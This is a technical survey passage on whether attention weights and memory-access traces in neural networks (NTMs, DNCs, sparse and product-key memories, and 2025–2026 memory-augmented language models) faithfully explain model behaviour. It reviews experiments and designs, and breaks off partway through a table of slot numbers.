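Content lookup can easily give the most weight to a slot that contributes little to the read, because cosine similarity ignores vector length. Suppose the key is (1, 0), one slot holds the remains of an erased record, (0.05, 0), and another holds (0.6, 0.8). At a key strength of β = 5.5, the nearly empty slot gets 0.9 of the weight and the other gets 0.1. The head reads about (0.105, 0.08), and the slot with the smaller weight supplies more than two thirds of the combined length of the two weighted vectors.

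*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) found, using 992 Wikipedia passages, that BERT gives separator tokens, full stops and commas a lot of attention, but their vectors are short, so they contribute little. For separator tokens, the correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. This supports an earlier suggestion that a head attends to a separator when it has nothing useful to read. Someone looking only at the weights would therefore overestimate how much these tokens contribute.

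BERT also seems to reduce the contribution of common words by shortening their vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (correlation 0.75), while attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06).

The length of a slot's contribution is only a first check, because two long contributions can cancel out, and a long contribution may point in a direction that doesn't affect the output. In a DNC, a researcher can also calculate a slot's direct contribution to the output scores exactly. The memory's part of those scores is Wr, where W is now the matrix that converts reads into output scores, so slot i contributes w(i)WM(i). This doesn't include any effect that the read has through the controller at later steps.

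### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have tested these problems most thoroughly on attention in text models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models that classify texts or answer questions about them. In these models, an encoder turns each word into a vector, and attention combines the vectors much as a read head combines memory slots. Their main encoder was an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector could contain information from the whole text. For comparison, they also used a simple encoder that processes each word separately.

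The first test compared how the attention weights and the gradient rank the words. The gradient measures how much a small change to each word would affect the output. The table shows the average correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relation.

| Task | LSTM encoder | Simple encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 |
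| bAbI, one supporting fact | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three supporting facts | 0.30 | 0.76 |

Deleting words one at a time and measuring the change in the output gave similar results. Agreement was better with the simple encoder, which suggests that mixing information between words causes much of the problem. However, the simple models were also considerably less accurate at answering questions.

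Jain and Wallace then kept the word vectors fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model put the largest weight on "waste", but other weights that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights for this review changed the predicted probability by a median of only 0.006. For many other texts, they could also make the weights almost as different as possible without changing the output by more than 0.01. The main exception was medical records that the model had classified as showing diabetes. A few words in these records reveal the diagnosis, and moving weight away from them changed the prediction.

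Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set an item's attention weight to zero instead of rearranging the weights. They rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one, so that the combined vector wouldn't shrink in a way the model had never seen. Their main models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes by attending to the sentences in each text, usually ten or fewer. In 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, the decision stayed the same whether they removed the most-attended sentence or a random one.

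This doesn't show that the model ignored its most-attended sentence, because several sentences may each have been enough for the decision. A fairer test is to count the items researchers have to remove before the decision changes. Serrano and Smith removed items in order of attention weight, then in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, following the gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals for more than half of the texts. In models without an encoder to mix information between words, the attention order worked about as well as the gradient order or better.

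Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had treated attention weights as independent of the model. A trained component computes these weights, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them separately for each text without showing that any model would produce the replacements. Replacements were also easy to find in this task, because the model only had to produce one number and an average film review had 179 words, each with its own weight. For a review of that length, keeping the prediction and the total weight fixed leaves at least 177 degrees of freedom, before requiring that no weight be negative.

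"Attention is not not Explanation" found that some of the tasks barely needed attention. Training models with equal attention weights on every word lowered the F1 score from 77.5 to 70.6 on diabetes records, but only from 96.4 to 96.0 on one set of news articles. If a model doesn't need its learned attention weights, showing that other weights would produce the same answer is not very informative.

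Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete adversarial models to make the same predictions as the originals with different attention weights. This worked on all four remaining tasks. The average difference from the original weights was at least 0.4, on a measure with a maximum of 0.69, and the adversaries were about as accurate as the originals. So tampering alone didn't explain why different weights could give similar predictions, though the effect was less extreme than Jain and Wallace had found.

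A final test measured the F1 scores of a simpler model, trained to combine its word vectors using weights from other models. This model processes each word separately.

| Task | Equal weights | Original model's weights | Adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 40.4 | 75.3 | 50.3 |
| Type of anaemia | 87.3 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| Sentiment of single sentences | 81.2 | 82.4 | 59.2 |
| Film reviews | 86.3 | 90.5 | 70.0 |

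On film reviews, the adversary itself scored 90.5, but its weights were a poor guide for the simpler model. The anaemia adversary was an exception, partly because its weights stayed closer to the original's. The original weights did pick out informative words, but this shows that the words are useful for the task, not that the original model relied on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that their results should make people cautious about looking for a single faithful explanation in attention weights.

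Attention weights seem less free to vary in question answering. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same kind of adversarial training failed to produce different weights for either question answering or judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### Where the dispute stood in 2026

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, extended the dispute to small language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. They had found that replacing articles, prepositions or punctuation could make a model's predictions worse, though which of these mattered depended on the model. If such tokens help because of the attention they receive, giving them more should help further. The researchers added a bonus to these tokens' attention scores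 in every layer, which raised the attention the tokens received by 16% to 24%.

The change had no effect on GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models, and it may have harmed the larger one. On the fourth model, OPT-1.3B, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they get. But they confirmed the increase only for tokens five places away and tested its effects at distances of 40 to 90. They also changed all the attention heads together, so the test could easily miss an individual head whose weights matter.

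Researchers still disagree about how to test whether an explanation is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter definition. Importance scores must predict the effects of interventions on the model, and those interventions must put the model into states that training has prepared it for. By this definition, a plot of weights is a hypothesis about what an intervention would do.

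### What carries over to external memory

The algebra applies to any weighted sum, including a read from external memory. Mixed information is also a problem for these reads, so La Rosa and colleagues ranked whole premises instead of single words.

How easily one can find alternative weights that give the same output depends heavily on the task. A classifier can reach the same yes-or-no answer from many combinations of words, but if a network has to copy a random vector, shuffling its read weights would nearly always produce the wrong output. The same is probably true of finding a route on the Underground map, where only one stored connection gives the next station. The attention experiments therefore don't show that traces from copying or route-finding are arbitrary.

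In another way, external memory is harder to interpret than the attention in Jain and Wallace's text classifiers. The output of those classifiers depended on the text only through the attention-weighted sum, whereas an NTM or a DNC can answer without using what it read from memory.

### Closing the direct route

To discourage DNCs from answering through the controller's direct connection to the output, Franke and colleagues proposed bypass dropout in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*. It randomly sets some of the signals on this connection to zero at each training step. The output becomes

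y = V(h ⊙ b) + Wr,

where h is the controller's output, V is a matrix of learned weights, and b is a random vector of zeros and ones. The network can't depend on any one of the direct signals, so it has more reason to learn to use the memory. With a dropout rate of 10%, the mean error on bAbI fell from 17.6% to 9.7% in DNCs that read only by content.

The trace also became easier to interpret when Franke and colleagues combined bypass dropout with a method that keeps the network's signals on a steady scale. The write gate mostly blocked articles and prepositions, and the allocation gate directed new information to unused slots and additions to existing ones. The memory influenced the output most when the network had to answer.

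But bypass dropout operates only during training. Afterwards the direct connection is fully active and the network may still use it, so a researcher has to check each trained network. La Rosa and colleagues did this by setting the controller's direct output to zero, and accuracy fell only from 72.1% to 68.8%.

### Keeping the hidden state away from the output

A memory trace can mislead when the controller also stores information in its own hidden state. In *Partially Non-Recurrent Controllers for Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, Taguchi and Tsuruoka (2018) found that some of their NTMs with LSTM controllers wrote a sequence to memory and then read from slots where they had not written it, yet their output was still partly correct. They concluded that the LSTM was remembering part of the sequence in its hidden state. They saw the same behaviour in every NTM of this kind that had failed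 to learn the copying task properly.

Their remedy was to give the controller two outputs. For a simple recurrent controller these are

h′ = φ(Ax + Br + b) and h = φ(Ax + Br + b + Ch_prev),

where x is the current input, r is the previous read, h_prev is the previous hidden state, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and A, B, C and b are learned. The heads receive h, so the controller can use its hidden state to decide where to read and write. The output layer receives only h′ and the new read vector. The LSTM version works in much the same way, and neither version adds any weights to the network.

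The table shows the average percentage of wrong bits over ten training runs. The number in brackets is how many runs solved the task completely.

| Model and task | Ordinary LSTM controller | Partly non-recurrent LSTM controller |
|---|---|---|
| NTM, copy | 11.0% (3) | 0.0% (10) |
| NTM, odd positions first | 5.7% (3) | 0.0% (10) |
| NTM, reverse | 8.9% (2) | 7.8% (3) |
| DNC, copy | 13.2% (3) | 3.3% (7) |
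| DNC, reverse | 7.7% (1) | 13.5% (3) |

On six bAbI question types, the change reduced the DNC's mean error from 15.0% to 3.2% and the NTM's from 12.6% to 7.3%.

This design still leaves a bypass, because the hidden state affects what the controller writes. The controller writes before it reads, so information can pass from the hidden state into a slot and out again within one step. When one of Taguchi and Tsuruoka's NTMs with a simple recurrent controller had to reverse a sequence, it wrote to several slots at every step and read from one. It got part of the output right without reading the stored sequence backwards. They suggest that it kept part of the sequence in its hidden state and passed it through the memory to the output in this way.

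A network can use its memory as a relay that stores information only briefly. Its trace still shows many reads and writes, and the output does depend on the reads. To detect the relay, a researcher needs to know when the network wrote what it read. A controller without a hidden state rules out this kind of relay.

### The Titan-Llama test

A bypass can also go unnoticed in a large language model. *Titan-Llama* (Pan and Behrouz, 2026) modifies Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose layers can normally attend to all earlier tokens. It limits attention in the first four layers to segments of 512 tokens and gives them an added memory for older text. This memory is a small neural network that learns associations between keys and values as the model reads. It has no slots, so it isn't an external memory in the sense of an NTM's matrix, but the same question arises of whether the model bypasses it.

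In the main version, the later layers could still attend to the whole text. Pan and Behrouz then restricted those layers to local segments too, so only the added memory could carry information from one segment to later ones. The table shows accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions about long documents. QuALITY uses articles and stories, and LongHealth uses clinical records.

| | QuALITY | LongHealth |
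|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.3% | 54.3% |
| Main version, without memory | 23.9% | 14.5% |
| Main version, with memory | 40.5% | 40.8% |
| All layers restricted, without memory | 26.8% | 15.8% |
| All layers restricted, with memory | 35.2% | 32.3% |

The memory carried some of the information, since it improved accuracy even when the later layers could not see the text directly. But the improvement was smaller than in the main version, at 8.4 percentage points instead of 16.6 on QuALITY and 16.5 instead of 26.3 on LongHealth. Much of the main version's performance therefore seems to have depended on the later layers' direct view of the text. Some of the drop may also have occurred because those layers came from a model trained with full attention.

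The difference was greater on tests of finding a single fact in a long text. At 8,000 tokens, the main version found the fact 96% of the time with the memory and never without it. But when Pan and Behrouz restricted the later layers, the model could no longer reliably retrieve information from earlier segments, even with the memory. The main version needed the memory apparently because it helped the later layers find the fact in the text, although the first result alone would reasonably suggest that the memory stored the fact. Removing a component only tests whether the model needs it, so finding out what the component can carry by itself also requires closing the other routes.

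### Interventions that would show a read mattered

Suppose a DNC has read a story and correctly answers that John is in the kitchen. When it answers, its read head places 0.9 of its weight on a slot it wrote while reading the sentence "John went to the kitchen". A researcher could test this read in three ways.

| Intervention | Result that would support the trace | Why the answer might stay the same |
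|---|---|---|
| Blank the slot | The network no longer answers "kitchen" | Another slot or the hidden state also holds the fact |
| Swap its contents with those of a slot that says John is in the garden, taken from another run | The answer becomes "garden" | The network answers from its hidden state |
| Force the head onto a slot that says Mary is in the office | The answer becomes "office" | The network ignores the read |

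Blanking the slot is the weakest of these tests because almost any damage can spoil an answer. The other two should produce a specific new answer, which is unlikely to appear by accident. Making the same changes to a slot that the head barely read would be a useful comparison.

If the researcher blanks the slot before the content lookup, the head will probably move to another slot, so the test changes the weighting as well as the contents. Blanking it after the lookup keeps the weighting fixed. A researcher who forces the weighting also has to decide whether later steps should start from the forced position or the original one, because that choice affects shifts, links and the release of slots.

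Repeating the test at different times also helps. If blanking the slot right after the write changes the answer, but blanking it just before the answer doesn't, the controller probably read the fact earlier and kept it in its hidden state. The controller would then still perform the final read, but wouldn't need it to produce the answer.

Finally, the network must be able to process the altered memory. Swapping slots between two runs gives it a vector of a kind it has seen before, although the encodings may differ if each run stores extra context in its slots. A DNC starts with an empty memory, so it has encountered blank slots, but a network that has never had to answer from a blank slot may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing fact. Training with occasional blanked slots would make the blanking test easier to interpret, though it might also lead the network to store duplicate copies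 of facts.

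## Which designs make memory access easier to inspect, and at what cost?

To inspect a memory fully, an observer has to see which slots the model used and what they held, show that the contents affected the output, and rule out that the model bypassed the memory. Some modifications to the DNC each help with one of these. Key masks show which part of a slot a lookup searched, link sharpening keeps long chains of reads from spreading across slots, memory tracking connects reads to inputs, and bypass dropout makes the network more likely to use what it reads. Other researchers have changed the memory more radically.

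| Design | What it makes easier | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only a few slots | Seeing which slots the model used | Updates can mix old and new contents |
| Picking a single slot | Seeing which slots the model used | Training is harder and can fail |
| Writing each slot once | Telling what a slot held | Memory fills up, and outdated facts remain |
| Reading and writing by text commands | Seeing the slots, telling what they held, and testing their effect | Training needs worked examples of every access |
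| Replacing feed-forward layers with a memory | Seeing part of a transformer's internal processing | Less accurate text prediction |

None of these designs closes every bypass.

### Reading a few slots at a time

An NTM gives every slot some weight, so anyone interpreting its trace has to decide which weights are too small to matter. *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* (Rae, Hunt and colleagues, 2016) introduced Sparse Access Memory (SAM), which mostly removes this problem. Each head reads only the K slots that best match its key (K is usually 4 or 8) and gives every other slot a weight of exactly zero. To avoid comparing the key with the whole memory, SAM searches an index that groups similar vectors.

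SAM also limits writing. The write weighting is

w = α[γ w_prev + (1 − γ) u],

where w_prev is the read weighting from the previous step and u puts all its weight on the slot that the network has left untouched for longest. The controller emits α, which scales the whole write, and γ, which sets the balance between updating the slots it has just read and filling a stale one.

SAM limits access to a few slots to make large memories practical. With a million slots, computing an output and its gradients took an NTM 12 seconds and SAM 7 milliseconds. Training on a 100-step sequence with 64,000 slots used 29 GiB of computer memory for the NTM and 7.8 MiB for SAM, not counting the space for the initial memory. SAM learned to copy about as quickly as the dense models and learned associative recall and priority sort faster. A sparse version of the DNC failed on only one of the 20 bAbI question types,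 so this restriction seems to reduce accuracy only slightly.

Sparse reading also makes the trace much shorter. Over 100 steps, a head in a dense model with 64,000 slots produces 6.4 million read weights, while a SAM head with K = 4 produces at most 400 nonzero weights. Slots with zero weight contribute nothing to what the head reads. During training, SAM also records each change to the memory and recovers earlier states by undoing the changes in reverse order. A researcher could use the same record to reconstruct what any slot held at any step.

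But the slots on this short list still hold vectors in a learned code. SAM's updates can make those vectors harder to decode, because SAM erases a stale slot before filling it but only adds to a slot it has just read. Suppose a slot holds (1, 0), and the controller writes (0, 1) to it with a weight of 0.9. An NTM that erased fully would leave (0.1, 0.9), but SAM leaves (1, 0.9). To replace the old value, the SAM controller would have to add a vector that cancels it. After several updates, a slot may hold the sum of several inputs. SAM's LSTM controller can also bypass the memory by storing information in its own state and sending it directly to the output.

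Sparse reads are easier to interpret if people already know what each slot contains. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, La Rosa describes Memory Wrap, an image classifier whose memory holds encodings of 100 randomly chosen training images. It weights the slots with sparsemax, which, unlike softmax, can give a slot a weight of exactly zero. An observer can look at the images with nonzero weight and see which ones the network puts in the same class as the new image. The observer doesn't need a decoder, but this memory can't store anything about the current input. The classifier also receives the new image's encoding directly, so an image with a large weight may have had little effect on the answer.

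### Picking a single slot

Gulcehre and colleagues built a version of the Dynamic NTM that treats each weighting as a set of probabilities and, during training, samples one slot from it. After training, it always picks the slot with the largest weight. Its trace therefore shows a single slot for each access.

Backpropagation can't train a sampled choice, so the researchers used Reinforce, which gives a weak training signal. The memory had 120 slots, so choosing one slot for each of ten sentences allows about 6 × 10²⁰ traces, and a wrong answer doesn't show which choice caused it. They reduced the noise in the signal by comparing each reward with the reward they would expect for that input, and added a training term that encouraged the network to keep exploring.

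The table shows the average error on bAbI. In the last column, training began mostly with soft weightings and gradually switched to single slots.

| Controller | Soft weighting | Single slot | Gradual switch to single slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, three lookups per step | 24.2% | 21.8% | – |
| No hidden state | 12.8% | 68.3% | 37.8% |

With a recurrent controller, picking a single slot helped slightly overall. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that some questions need precise retrieval. On questions about lists and sets, for example, the error fell from 11.0% to 0.7%. Without a hidden state, the network did far worse than an ordinary LSTM, which had an error of 36.4%. Both designs should make memory access easier to inspect, because a controller without a hidden state can't use one to carry information around the memory, and single-slot access doesn't spread weight over several slots.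 However, the two together were very hard to train.

After training the network with soft weightings and no hidden state, the researchers also made it use only its highest-weighted slot, and its error rose from 12.8% to 57.2%. The smaller weights evidently mattered, so a summary of this network's trace that listed only the strongest slot at each step would describe a much less accurate network.

A single-slot trace also needs careful interpretation. In the one story that Gulcehre and colleagues plotted, the network found the correct supporting fact. For writing, however, they showed only the last of the three steps, explaining that with single-slot access the model usually reads empty slots. Their design includes a slot where reads and writes have no effect, which should make some idle accesses easy to recognise.

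Zaremba and Sutskever also trained discrete access with Reinforce, but their evidence is limited. Only one of their five tasks gave the model a memory tape, while the others used just the input tape. The controller also received a window of values around the memory head, so the head's position doesn't fully show what the controller read. Success depended heavily on the controller's architecture.

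*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language* (2021) notes that Zaremba and Sutskever's model either converged in under 20,000 updates or got stuck, and reports the same pattern in its own experiments on balanced brackets. Another model with discrete tapes, in *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (2015), implements a program "without being human-readable", so an exact record of its head movements doesn't explain the rule that produced them.

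### Writing each slot once

If a network writes to each slot only once, everything in the slot comes from a single step. La Rosa's simplified DNC does this until its memory is full. In *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020), the first access to a slot is always a write, and every later access is a read. Access is also discrete, so choosing a slot becomes an ordinary classification problem, and training is orders of magnitude faster. But the training data must include examples of correct memory access, so someone has to know a suitable procedure in advance.

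A write-once memory needs a slot for every write, even when a new record only updates an old one. La Rosa explains that when the simplified DNC runs out of empty slots, it overwrites the least used slots, which are the ones it wrote first. In the maze task, the agent would first lose the record of its starting position, which it may still need at the junction.

Changing facts cause a different problem, because content-based addressing may not single out the latest record. Suppose John moves ten times and the network stores each move in a new slot. A key for John that matches all ten records equally well gives the latest only 0.1 of the weight. Each record could include a time code, but the code would have to make a large difference to the match. If it gave the latest record a lead of 0.1 in cosine similarity over the others, that record would get 0.23 of the weight at β = 10 and 0.94 at β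 = 50. Temporal links could help a head reach the latest record, but the simplified DNC has none.

A network can still answer accurately despite these difficulties. The memory networks of Sukhbaatar and colleagues store each sentence as it arrives and never revise it. With 10,000 training examples per question type, their error was 0.3% on questions that require two supporting facts about people and objects moving around. The recurrent Dynamic NTM of Gulcehre and colleagues, using soft weightings, had an error of 46.7% on the same questions. Gulcehre and colleagues attributed the memory networks' overall advantage to the difficulty of learning to store and manipulate complex inputs. For short stories, a memory that the network can't revise may be easier to inspect and lead to more accurate answers, but its drawbacks should matter more for long inputs.

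### Reading and writing by text commands

A language model can also access memory by writing commands. Sung, Hartmann and Zhou (2026), in *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory*, trained small transformers to solve problems step by step and save intermediate results. When the model solves a subproblem, it outputs a write command with an index and a value, and an ordinary program stores the value. If the subproblem comes up again, the model outputs a read command with the same index, and the program inserts the stored value into the text.

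The main task was the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. An index might stand for "the first three items, with a capacity of 12", and the value would be the best total for that subproblem. The comparison model has no external memory, so it has to solve a subproblem again each time it recurs. Both models delete finished working from their context and keep only the result. The table gives results for transformers with 25.2 million parameters.

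| Items | Accuracy without memory | Accuracy with memory | Seconds without memory | Seconds with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 98% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 91% | 98% | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 74% | 97% | 24.6 | 10.2 |

The memory saves time only when the model would otherwise repeat a lot of work. On a shortest-path task with no repeated subproblems, the model with memory took about three times as long as the comparison model. It was less accurate at the smaller of two sizes, and at the larger size it was more accurate only on some graphs.

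This trace gives the exact index and value in readable form, so an observer needs neither a threshold for small weights nor a decoder. However, the model chooses a memory slot by generating text rather than by soft attention, and it learns to do so by imitating worked solutions that include every read and write. Such solutions are easy to generate for the knapsack problem because a known algorithm solves it. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended reasoning would be harder, and that their model has difficulty learning when to use its memory from text prediction alone.

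The model's final context is an incomplete record of its memory access, because the system deletes memory commands along with the rest of the finished working and removes attempts to read values that don't exist. An observer would need a separate log of every command.

Sung and colleagues could check the memory directly because the correct value for each index is known. In their smallest model (0.4 million parameters), 93% of the stored values it accessed on six-item problems were correct, but only 68% of its final answers were. The model must therefore have made many of its mistakes elsewhere.

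They also trained a model with 3.17 million parameters on the same worked solutions but without memory, so it had to generate the "retrieved" values itself. With ten items, its accuracy was 63.8%, compared with 91.8% for the model with memory. With four items, the accuracies were 98.4% and 98.8%, so a transformer can evidently work out the values on small problems without retrieving them. Explicit indices at least make it easy to change one stored value and see whether the final answer changes to match.

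### Replacing feed-forward layers with a memory

A transformer's feed-forward layers process each token's vector separately, after attention has combined information from different tokens. It is hard to tell what they do from their weights. Zanarini, Ferrari and Lamma (2026), in *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)*, replaced all 16 feed-forward layers of a small language model with memories. Each memory has 128 slots and a table of learned links between them, and it processes each token in four steps:

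1. Compare the token's vector with every slot to get a source weighting.
2. Follow the links from the source slots, add scores for how well each slot suits the token, and apply a softmax to get a target weighting.
3. Read the memory with each weighting and subtract the source vector from the target vector.
4. Rescale the difference and add it to the token's vector.

The slots are learned landmarks that the model uses for every text, and their contents change only slowly as it runs. They don't hold facts from the text, as an NTM's slots might. A trace shows which landmarks each token moved between.

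The table compares GMT with an ordinary transformer that has the same number of layers but more parameters. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The other rows give accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

| | GMT | Ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 82.2 million | 103.0 million |
| Perplexity | 36.6 | 26.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 37.5% | 38.9% |
| PIQA | 57.8% | 59.5% |
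| HellaSwag | 26.7% | 26.9% |
| WinoGrande | 51.5% | 50.5% |

The close scores on the last two tests mean little, since guessing would give 25% on HellaSwag and 50% on WinoGrande. The difference in perplexity is clearer, though some of it may come from GMT's smaller size.

GMT depends on its memories. When Zanarini and colleagues disabled them, the share of repeated four-word sequences in its output rose from 2% to 82%. But this doesn't show that the links matter. The model adds the link weights, which are at most 1, to the scores inside the softmax, so a link can multiply a slot's weight by at most e ≈ 2.7 relative to a slot with no link. During training, the strongest link from each slot averaged less than 0.283, and a link of 0.283 would raise the target's relative weight by only about a third. A clear pattern in the link table may therefore have had little effect on where a token went.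 The researchers list replacing the links with uniform or shuffled ones as future work.

Blur is a problem here too. Zanarini and colleagues describe one slot as a source for verbs that passes some of them to a slot for prepositions. They report an entropy (a measure of spread) of 4.61 to 4.70 for the source weightings of these verbs. If they used natural logarithms, as in their formulas, that is equivalent to spreading the weight evenly over 100 to 110 of the 128 slots. The "verb slot" only had the largest share of a very blurred weighting. In the last layer, about 95% of tokens went to the same target slot in all three of the texts they examined, so the trace is easy to read but gives almost no information about the text.

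The GMT paper calls the model structurally interpretable because its weightings and links are explicit parts of the computation, but it doesn't claim that the model is fully transparent. It describes its plots as diagnostics and says that stronger conclusions would require interventions, repeated training runs and a comparison model of the same size. GMT also keeps ordinary attention, and each token's vector can bypass the memory unchanged.

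### Testing designs with people

Zanarini and colleagues interpreted their own plots, so it isn't clear whether other people would draw the same conclusions. They don't report asking people to interpret a trace, and neither do Rae and colleagues or Sung and colleagues. Annotators did prefer PeTra's memory operations to the Referential Reader's, but that comparison measured how well the slots matched the annotators' idea of tracking a person.

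A stricter test would measure whether people can use a trace to predict the model's behaviour. Researchers could show participants a trace, tell them that one slot's contents will change, and ask what the model will answer. A comparison group would see only the input and the original answer. If the participants who saw the trace predicted no better than the comparison group, making the trace shorter or sharper would not have made the model easier to understand in any useful way.

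## How far can memory access be inspected in recent language models?

A DNC has numbered slots, so a trace of its memory access can list the slots it read. Some language models from 2025 and 2026 have memories without numbered slots. The access an observer can record depends on which parts of the memory the model can address separately.

Some models search a large table of slots by key, much as an NTM does. Others store internal vectors from earlier text, called memory tokens, and read them with attention. Linear-attention and state-space models instead compress earlier text into a fixed-size state, and Tan and colleagues note that these models can't retrieve past tokens individually.

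| Kind of memory | What has an address | What a trace would record | What guides a read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slots found by key | Each slot | Slot numbers and weights for every token | Content |
| Memory tokens | Each stored vector | Attention weights in every layer | Content, and possibly order |
| Compressed state | Nothing smaller than the whole state | Every update and every query | Content, fading with age |

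Many models combine several of these. None of them gives a record as readable as the text commands in Sung and colleagues' models.

### Finding a few slots among a million

Comparing a query with a million keys for every token would be slow. Product keys, which Lample and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoid this by splitting each key in two. The model stores two lists of half-keys, and every pair of half-keys, one from each list, is the address of a slot. The model splits the query in two, scores each half against its own list, and adds the two scores to get a slot's score.

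Suppose each list has three half-keys, which gives nine slots. The numbers in brackets are the scores of the half-keys, and the model has to find the two highest-scoring slots.

| | X (3) | Y (1) | Z (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (5) | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| B (4) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| C (1) | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The model keeps the best two half-keys from each list (A and B, X and Y), computes only the four sums they can form, and picks AX and BX. This shortcut always finds the best two slots. C scores lower than A and B, so any slot that uses C scores lower than the two slots that combine A and B with the same second half. With 1,024 half-keys in each list, the model can search 1,048,576 slots by scoring 2,048 half-keys and then comparing a small number of sums.

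Product keys also affect how to read a trace. AX and BX were both selected partly because X matched well, so slots that appear together in a trace may have been selected because they share a half-key.

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced three feed-forward layers of a transformer with lookups of this kind. A model with 1.3 billion ordinary parameters and 64 million slots came close on factual questions to Llama 7B, which was trained with ten times as much computation. The keys and values are trained weights that stay fixed while the model reads a text. A trace of memory access therefore contains reads but no writes, and it can't show which of the trillion training tokens shaped a slot. The three layers also share one table, so the model can read the same slot at different stages of processing.

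### Choosing which slots to train

Access records can be useful even if nobody can interpret the slots. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used them to teach a model new facts without damaging what it already knew. Their model had a million slots and read 128 of them for each token. For every batch of training text, they gave each slot i the score

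[c(i) / Σ c(j)] × log[(B + 1) / (b(i) + 1)],

where c(i) is the number of times the batch accessed the slot, B is the number of batches in a background sample of ordinary web text, and b(i) is the number of those batches that accessed it. They then trained only the highest-scoring slots.

The background sample had 1,000 batches. A slot accessed in all of them scores 0, however often the model accesses it on the new text, because the second factor is log(1,001/1,001) = 0. For a slot accessed in only ten batches, the second factor is log(1,001/11), or about 4.5.

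The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, training 500 slots at a time. Its F1 score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when they trained all of a comparison model's weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices. When they ranked slots by raw access counts instead, the model learned about as much but forgot more. They suggest that some heavily used slots serve general purposes, such as predicting syntax. Someone looking for the busiest slots in a trace would tend to find these general-purpose slots.

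Lin and colleagues also looked for the slots that the model accessed both for every paraphrase of a fact and for the matching question, and typically found 100 to 500. The table gives three examples, with the smallest number of slots that the researchers had to train before the model answered correctly.

| Fact | Slots that every version accessed | Slots to train |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a swimmer's ban | 477 | 25 |
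| Name of the cat in *Rising Damp* | 169 | 25 |
| First US-born winner of golf's British Open | 193 | 100 |

So there is no single slot for the cat in *Rising Damp*. The experiment also shows where a new fact can go without doing much damage, but not where the model stored an old one. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to existing trained models and again finds little forgetting when it updates only selected slots.

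### Slots that change as the model reads

*Fast-weight Product Key Memory* describes FwPKM, which uses product keys but rewrites its slots while it reads, as an NTM does. The model in its case study has 12 layers, with a separate memory of 262,144 slots at layer 2 and another at layer 10. Each token reads eight slots from each memory. The model processes text in chunks, usually of 512 tokens:

1. Each token produces a query, and the lookup returns a weighted sum of eight slots.
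2. At the end of the chunk, the model compares each of these sums with a target vector that it computed from the following token.
3. It moves the slots towards their targets with one step of gradient descent. If a slot served several tokens, it averages their corrections.

For a slot that only one token read, the update is

V(i) ← V(i) + g w(i)(v − r),

where V(i) is the slot's vector, w(i) is its weight, r is the vector that the lookup returned, v is the target, and g is a gate between 0 and 1. If the keys stay the same, repeating the lookup returns r + g Σ w(i)² (v − r). With g = 1 and eight equal weights, this is only an eighth of the way from r to v. Four passes would cover about 41% of the distance.

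This may partly explain why rereading helps so much. In tests that hid short codes in a long text, some FwPKM models found the right code less than 10% of the time after one pass, but often more than 50% after two and over 70% after further passes.

FwPKM looks up memory slots by content alone. But each slot stores information about the token that came next, so a query that resembles an earlier token retrieves what followed it, as an induction head does in an ordinary transformer. FwPKM makes this shift to the next token when it writes, so a record of its reads would not show it.

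### One prompt with 96 retrieved slots

The case study follows one prompt of about 4,000 tokens, which contained five labeled six-digit codes. The model read the text four times and then produced the code for one of the labels. For each digit, the researchers listed the eight slots the model read in each of its two memories, and counted a slot as a hit if it held the correct next digit. About two thirds of the 96 slots were hits. For the first digit, only 7 of the 16 were hits, and some of the others held digits from the wrong codes, but the model still got all six digits right.

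The researchers describe this as a consensus in which many slots make up for individual errors. The slot numbers suggest that the votes aren't independent. Each list has 512 half-keys, so dividing a slot's number by 512 gives its first half-key as the quotient and its second as the remainder. These are the seven hits for the first digit:

| Slot | First half-key | Second half-key |
|---|---|---|
| 161817 | 316 | 25 |
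| 161945 | 316 | 153 |
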